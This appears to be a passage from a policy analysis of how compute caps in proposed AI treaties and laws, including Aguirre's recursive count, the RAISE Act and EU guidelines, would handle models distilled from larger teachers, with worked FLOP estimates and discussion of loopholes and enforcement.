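Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for hard caps on the compute used both to train AI and to run it. The book's *Appendixes* define how to count this compute, using what Aguirre calls a compute causal graph. To find a model's total, an accountant would trace back every earlier computation that could have changed its output, including the model's own training, the preparation of its data, and the compute any other model used to generate some of that data. The accountant would then trace the other model's computations in the same way, stopping only where a person made a significant change to the input.

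In symbols, let $G(S)$ be the set of computations behind a student $S$. If $R_S$ is the student's own training and data preparation, and $I_k$ is the work that teacher $T_k$ did for it, then

$$G(S) = R_S \cup \bigcup_k \big(I_k \cup G(T_k)\big), \qquad C(S) = \sum_{x \in G(S)} \text{FLOP}(x).$$

Because $G(S)$ is a set, each computation counts only once. Suppose a student's two teachers share a base model that took $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and each teacher then took another $10^{25}$ FLOP. Together, the teachers add $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to the student's total, not $2 \times 10^{26}$.

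The recursive count would also cover chains of distillation. If Kimi K2.5 did learn from Claude's answers, the total for a model that later learned from Kimi would also include Claude's training compute, which a rule that counts only the immediate teacher's own training would leave out.

Aguirre's own training cap is $10^{27}$ FLOP, so the worked example would be well within it. Counting the teacher's compute would still matter, because Aguirre also proposes strict liability for the developers of the most dangerous systems, who would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their model's total is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the cap, which means $10^{26}$ FLOP at most. Both versions of the student would narrowly miss that exemption because of the teacher's compute. If the same count were used with the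 MIRI draft's cap, both versions would exceed the cap by a factor of about a hundred.

The exception for human changes is the weak point. A developer could hire people to edit the teacher's answers and then argue that the chain stops there. At ten minutes per answer, editing the 1.9 million answers in the second case would take about 160 people one year, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Editing a thousand reasoning traces would take one person about a month. Aguirre doesn't define a significant change. A treaty would have to, perhaps based on whether the person supplied the reasoning or only reworded it.

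*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* has a narrower rule. Its main principle is that developers should count all the compute they spend upstream of the finished system, including on training a teacher. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly by distillation from R1 without including R1's training in the budget that the press widely quoted. However, developers would not have to count the compute behind open resources they get for free, so the result for the worked example depends on who owns the teacher.

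| Source of the teacher | Student trained on probabilities | Student fine-tuned on text |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained it | $1.05 \times 10^{26}$, illegal | $1.01 \times 10^{26}$, illegal |
| The developer downloaded it | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$, illegal | $9.1 \times 10^{23}$, legal |

If the developer buys answers from another company, the purchase counts, and the developer may estimate the compute behind it. It is less clear whether the estimate should include any of that company's training compute.

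*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* defends the exemption for open resources on the grounds that records of how they were made are often unreliable, and that they already give everyone a minimum level of ability without effort. The second argument has some force for a treaty, since a student distilled from an open-weight model will rarely do much that its teacher can't. But the student is easier to hide and may combine the skills of several teachers. Exempting open-weight models would also exempt the teachers that developers under a treaty could most easily get.

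The paper suggests one exception, for resources that the developer itself released within about six months before starting the new model. Without this exception, a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave that model's compute out of the count. The exception would also stop a company from avoiding the count by publishing its teacher's probabilities and immediately training on them, though it could still do so by waiting about six months.

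### The evidence for a tenfold lower cap

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the compute threshold for models trained with distillation or similar methods, which would avoid the need to trace the teacher's compute. The threshold would fall by the same factor as the method reduces training compute, which they estimate at up to about ten. A tenfold reduction would lower the MIRI draft's cap to $10^{23}$ FLOP for distilled models.

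The evidence comes from quite different measurements. Two of the methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, are not distillation in the strict sense. In kickstarting, a new reinforcement learning agent learns from trained ones and can surpass them. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one.

| Example | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | 10 times less compute | ChatGPT, one of its teachers |
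| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller | BERT, its teacher |
| DistilBERT | 40 percent smaller | BERT, its teacher |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute | Llama 2 7B, its teacher |
| MiniLLM | 60 percent less compute | Undistilled models with the same performance |
| Kickstarting | 9.58 times fewer steps | An agent trained from scratch |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute | Matching the earlier agent |
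| Reincarnation | 2 to 5 times less compute | Surpassing the earlier agent |

Most of the language-model figures compare a student with its teacher, which doesn't show how much compute distillation saves. A model ten times smaller than its teacher takes about a tenth of the compute to train on the same text, even without distillation. The saving is the difference between the student's compute and the compute an undistilled model would need to reach the same ability. Only the MiniLLM figure of 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5, measures this for language models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments they rely on were not designed to measure savings.

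A factor of 2.5 agrees well with scaling laws and controlled experiments, where the saving is mostly between 1.5 and 3 times. A factor of ten is therefore closer to an upper limit for broad ability than to a typical value. If the real saving is threefold, a distilled model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP would be about as capable as an undistilled one trained with $3 \times 10^{23}$, while developers without a teacher could still legally use $10^{24}$. This would give developers a strong reason to hide their teachers or do without them.

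For a single skill, though, even a factor of ten may be too low. The fine-tuning that produced s1 nearly doubled a model's score on contest mathematics, using less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's original training compute. No fixed factor can describe both effects. A lower cap would also apply equally to a student that learned everything from a teacher and one that saw a few billion tokens of the teacher's text at the end of training. In the second case of the worked example, fine-tuning takes 0.2 percent of the student's training compute, yet it would reduce the student's legal limit by 90 percent.

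For ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos propose a more lenient rule. It would count only when it exceeds 15 percent of the model's original training compute. They chose this level by asking how much extra training produces an improvement that researchers can distinguish from noise, which they put at a 2 percent fall in loss. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, the required increase is

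$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144,$$

or 14.4 percent. The fine-tuning in the worked example is far below this, even with the teacher's inference included. So is the fine-tuning of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, at less than 0.1 percent. The 15 percent rule assumes that small amounts of fine-tuning rarely give a model new general abilities, and results with reasoning traces have since made this assumption doubtful. Pistillo and Villalobos do mention an exception, a training method that greatly improved a model with 0.1 to 1 percent of its original compute.

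The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) set an even higher cutoff for developers who modify their own models. A modification would be presumed to change a model's systemic risk if it used more than a third of the threshold compute, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is more than 1,600 times the compute used for fine-tuning in the worked example.

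### A rule triggered by the teacher

Under the other proposal from Pistillo and Villalobos, if the teacher exceeded the compute threshold, the student would be subject to the same rules, regardless of the student's own compute or whether anyone had released the teacher. They designed this for laws that require reporting and safety tests. In a treaty with a compute cap, it would effectively ban training new models on the outputs of any model above the cap.

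Such a ban would fit the MIRI draft fairly well. People could keep using existing large models but could not legally train new models on their answers. The ban would cover both cases in the worked example, and an inspector would only need to know that the teacher had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP, not by how much. It would not cover a student of gpt-oss-20b, because that teacher is under the cap. A treaty could use the lower cap for students of such teachers, as Pistillo and Villalobos intend.

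New York nearly adopted a rule of this kind. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above \$100 million. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than \$5 million. Large developers would have had to write safety protocols for both kinds of model and report safety incidents.

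The clause would probably not have covered the student in the worked example, even if the teacher had taken slightly more than $10^{26}$ operations. Training the student takes about 500,000 H100-hours, which would cost \$1.5 million at \$3 an hour. The student would pass the \$5 million floor only if the price rose to about \$10 an hour. Running the teacher over the training text would cost another \$6.7 million at \$3 an hour, but the act counted only the final training run. In the second case, fine-tuning the student would cost about \$3,000.

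The definition of distillation was also narrow. It covered only supervised learning in which a larger model or its output trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Most students are weaker than their teachers, so their developers could have argued that the definition didn't apply. The definition would also have excluded amplify-and-distil loops between models of the same size, and models distilled from a student.

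The biggest limit was that the duties applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than \$100 million on training such models. A small company that distilled someone else's model would have had no duties. The clause therefore mainly concerned large companies that distilled large models into cheaper ones, and it would have done little to stop a developer from getting around a cap.

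The distillation provision was later removed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original and defines a frontier model by compute alone. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model, but the text doesn't mention distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms the removal and reports that the new definition is nearly word for word the one in California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

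Under both laws, the student's compute in the worked example is below 1 percent of the $10^{26}$ threshold, however it learned from the teacher. New York's removal of its distillation clause is weak evidence that such a clause can't work. Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but her objection was to the bill in general. Most of the changes brought the bill into line with California's law, and New York had never tried to enforce the clause.

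Earlier American rules did no better. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and the next administration revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had no provision for reused models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some modified copies of very large models, but not a new small model that learned from one. An earlier version of the bill also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with $10^{26}$ operations in 2024. That test would apply to a strong student without anyone counting its teacher's compute, though the developer would have to predict the student's performance.

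### Epoch AI's criticism of compute counts

In an essay written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that even a complete count may be a poor guide to ability. The essay notes that most policies count only the student's training and cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Like the examples above, this compares a student with its teacher and doesn't measure how much compute distillation saved.

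Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, according to Epoch AI, which calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. At the same ratio, the teacher in the worked example would generate about 280 billion tokens and bring the project's total to $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just over the cap. A rule that counts the teacher's inference can therefore stop distillation on the scale of phi-4, but not on the scale that DeepSeek used for its students.

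Models also help train other models in ways that are harder to count. A model may filter a developer's training data or design the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, as with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. A reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, can take considerable compute to train, but the European guidelines exclude that compute.

Epoch AI's deeper objection is that a FLOP of one kind of training can add far more ability than a FLOP of another. It estimates that OpenAI's reasoning training took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The resulting model, o1, scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond with long reasoning, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. (OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o.) Adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's assumes that every FLOP adds the same ability, and the worked example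 shows that this is badly wrong. By the scaling law, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities is about as good as an undistilled model trained with $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Counting only the student's own training understates that figure by a factor of 2.3, and counting all of the teacher's compute overstates it by a factor of 50.

The essay recommends research on better measures, more testing of finished models, and rules for particular uses of AI or for whole companies. It does not reject compute thresholds for choosing which models to examine, because the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most compute.

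### One teacher and thousands of students

If a thousand developers distil from the same teacher, a rule that includes the teacher's training compute adds $10^{26}$ FLOP to each student's total. The totals would then add up to more than $10^{29}$ FLOP, although the teacher was trained only once. This would be a serious error in a calculation of energy use, but not in a treaty, where the count is a proxy for what each model can do. A student doesn't become less capable because other students had the same teacher.

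Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be worse, because the treaty would restrict each copy of a dangerous model less as developers made more copies. With a thousand students, each would be assigned $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the total in the second case would be $1.01 \times 10^{24}$, slightly over the cap. With two thousand, the total would be $9.6 \times 10^{23}$, which is under the cap and therefore legal.

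The objection is right that a full count is a poor measure of the student's ability. The teacher trigger avoids this problem because it isn't meant to measure how much the student gained. It forbids a way of training, much as the cap forbids training runs above a certain size, and a treaty's drafters would have to defend it as a ban on a training method.

### Model-written text on the web

Under a strict recursive count, if a student's training data includes even one unedited web page written by a chatbot, the training compute of the model behind that chatbot is added to the student's total. Nearly every new model trained on recent web text could then exceed a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, including models whose developers never used a teacher. The teacher trigger would have the same effect if it covered any use of a large model's output.

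The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data solves this problem, but it also lets developers train on a teacher's public outputs without counting the compute that generated them. The 1.2 million traces behind OpenThinker3, for example, are public and would qualify. Anyone could also post a teacher's answers online for others to use.

A treaty could exempt general web text but still count collections made by querying a model, which usually have a known origin and a uniform format. Inspectors could enforce this rule fairly easily against developers who download a well-known dataset, but a developer who mixed the teacher's answers into billions of web pages would be much harder to catch.

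### Teachers of unknown size

Owners of closed models rarely publish the models' size or training compute, so a student's developer may be unable to calculate total compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would allow reasonable estimates, based partly on the market price of compute, if developers explain them in an itemised report that auditors can check. It also recommends a separate threshold for cost. A developer who buys 10 billion tokens at \$10 per million may not know how many operations they took, but will have an invoice for \$100,000.

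Estimates are good enough to identify most large teachers but too rough to show whether a student close to the cap is under it. With the 30 percent error that the Commission allows, a developer who reported $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP could have used $1.17 \times 10^{24}$. The student in the worked example could therefore be over the cap even though its reported compute is under it, before any of the teacher's compute is counted.

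In new projects, chips that count their own operations could record both the student's training and the teacher's inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews designs for such chips and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that widespread use would take another four years. The chips could not recover the compute behind a teacher trained earlier on ordinary hardware, or show that a file of training text came from a hidden model in another building. Pistillo and Villalobos recognise this limit in their example of an "incognito" teacher that its owner never releases. Finding such a teacher depends entirely on how thoroughly regulators look for undeclared models.

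### The burden on small developers

A teacher trigger would also affect companies with no interest in evading a treaty. *AI Essentials*, from Engine, a group that represents American startups, gives the example of a startup that distils a small model to analyse medical records or legal contracts. A teacher trigger would mean extra paperwork for such a company under a disclosure law, but would make its product illegal under a treaty that bans models above the cap.

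Pistillo and Villalobos expect the burden to be small because fewer than 40 organisations had developed models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by the end of 2024. But a teacher trigger also applies to the much larger group of developers who use those models as teachers. The same paper reports more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Not all of them involved a teacher, but the number gives some idea of how many projects a regulator might have to examine. A cap of $10^{23}$ would also affect far more original models than today's laws do, since hundreds had already passed that level.

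A minimum size would protect small developers, which was presumably the purpose of the \$5 million floor in the RAISE Act. However, that floor would have exempted almost every student model in the experiments with reasoning traces. A treaty could instead exempt narrow uses, for example by allowing a student that reads contracts but not one that can do general research. Inspectors would then have to test what each student can do.
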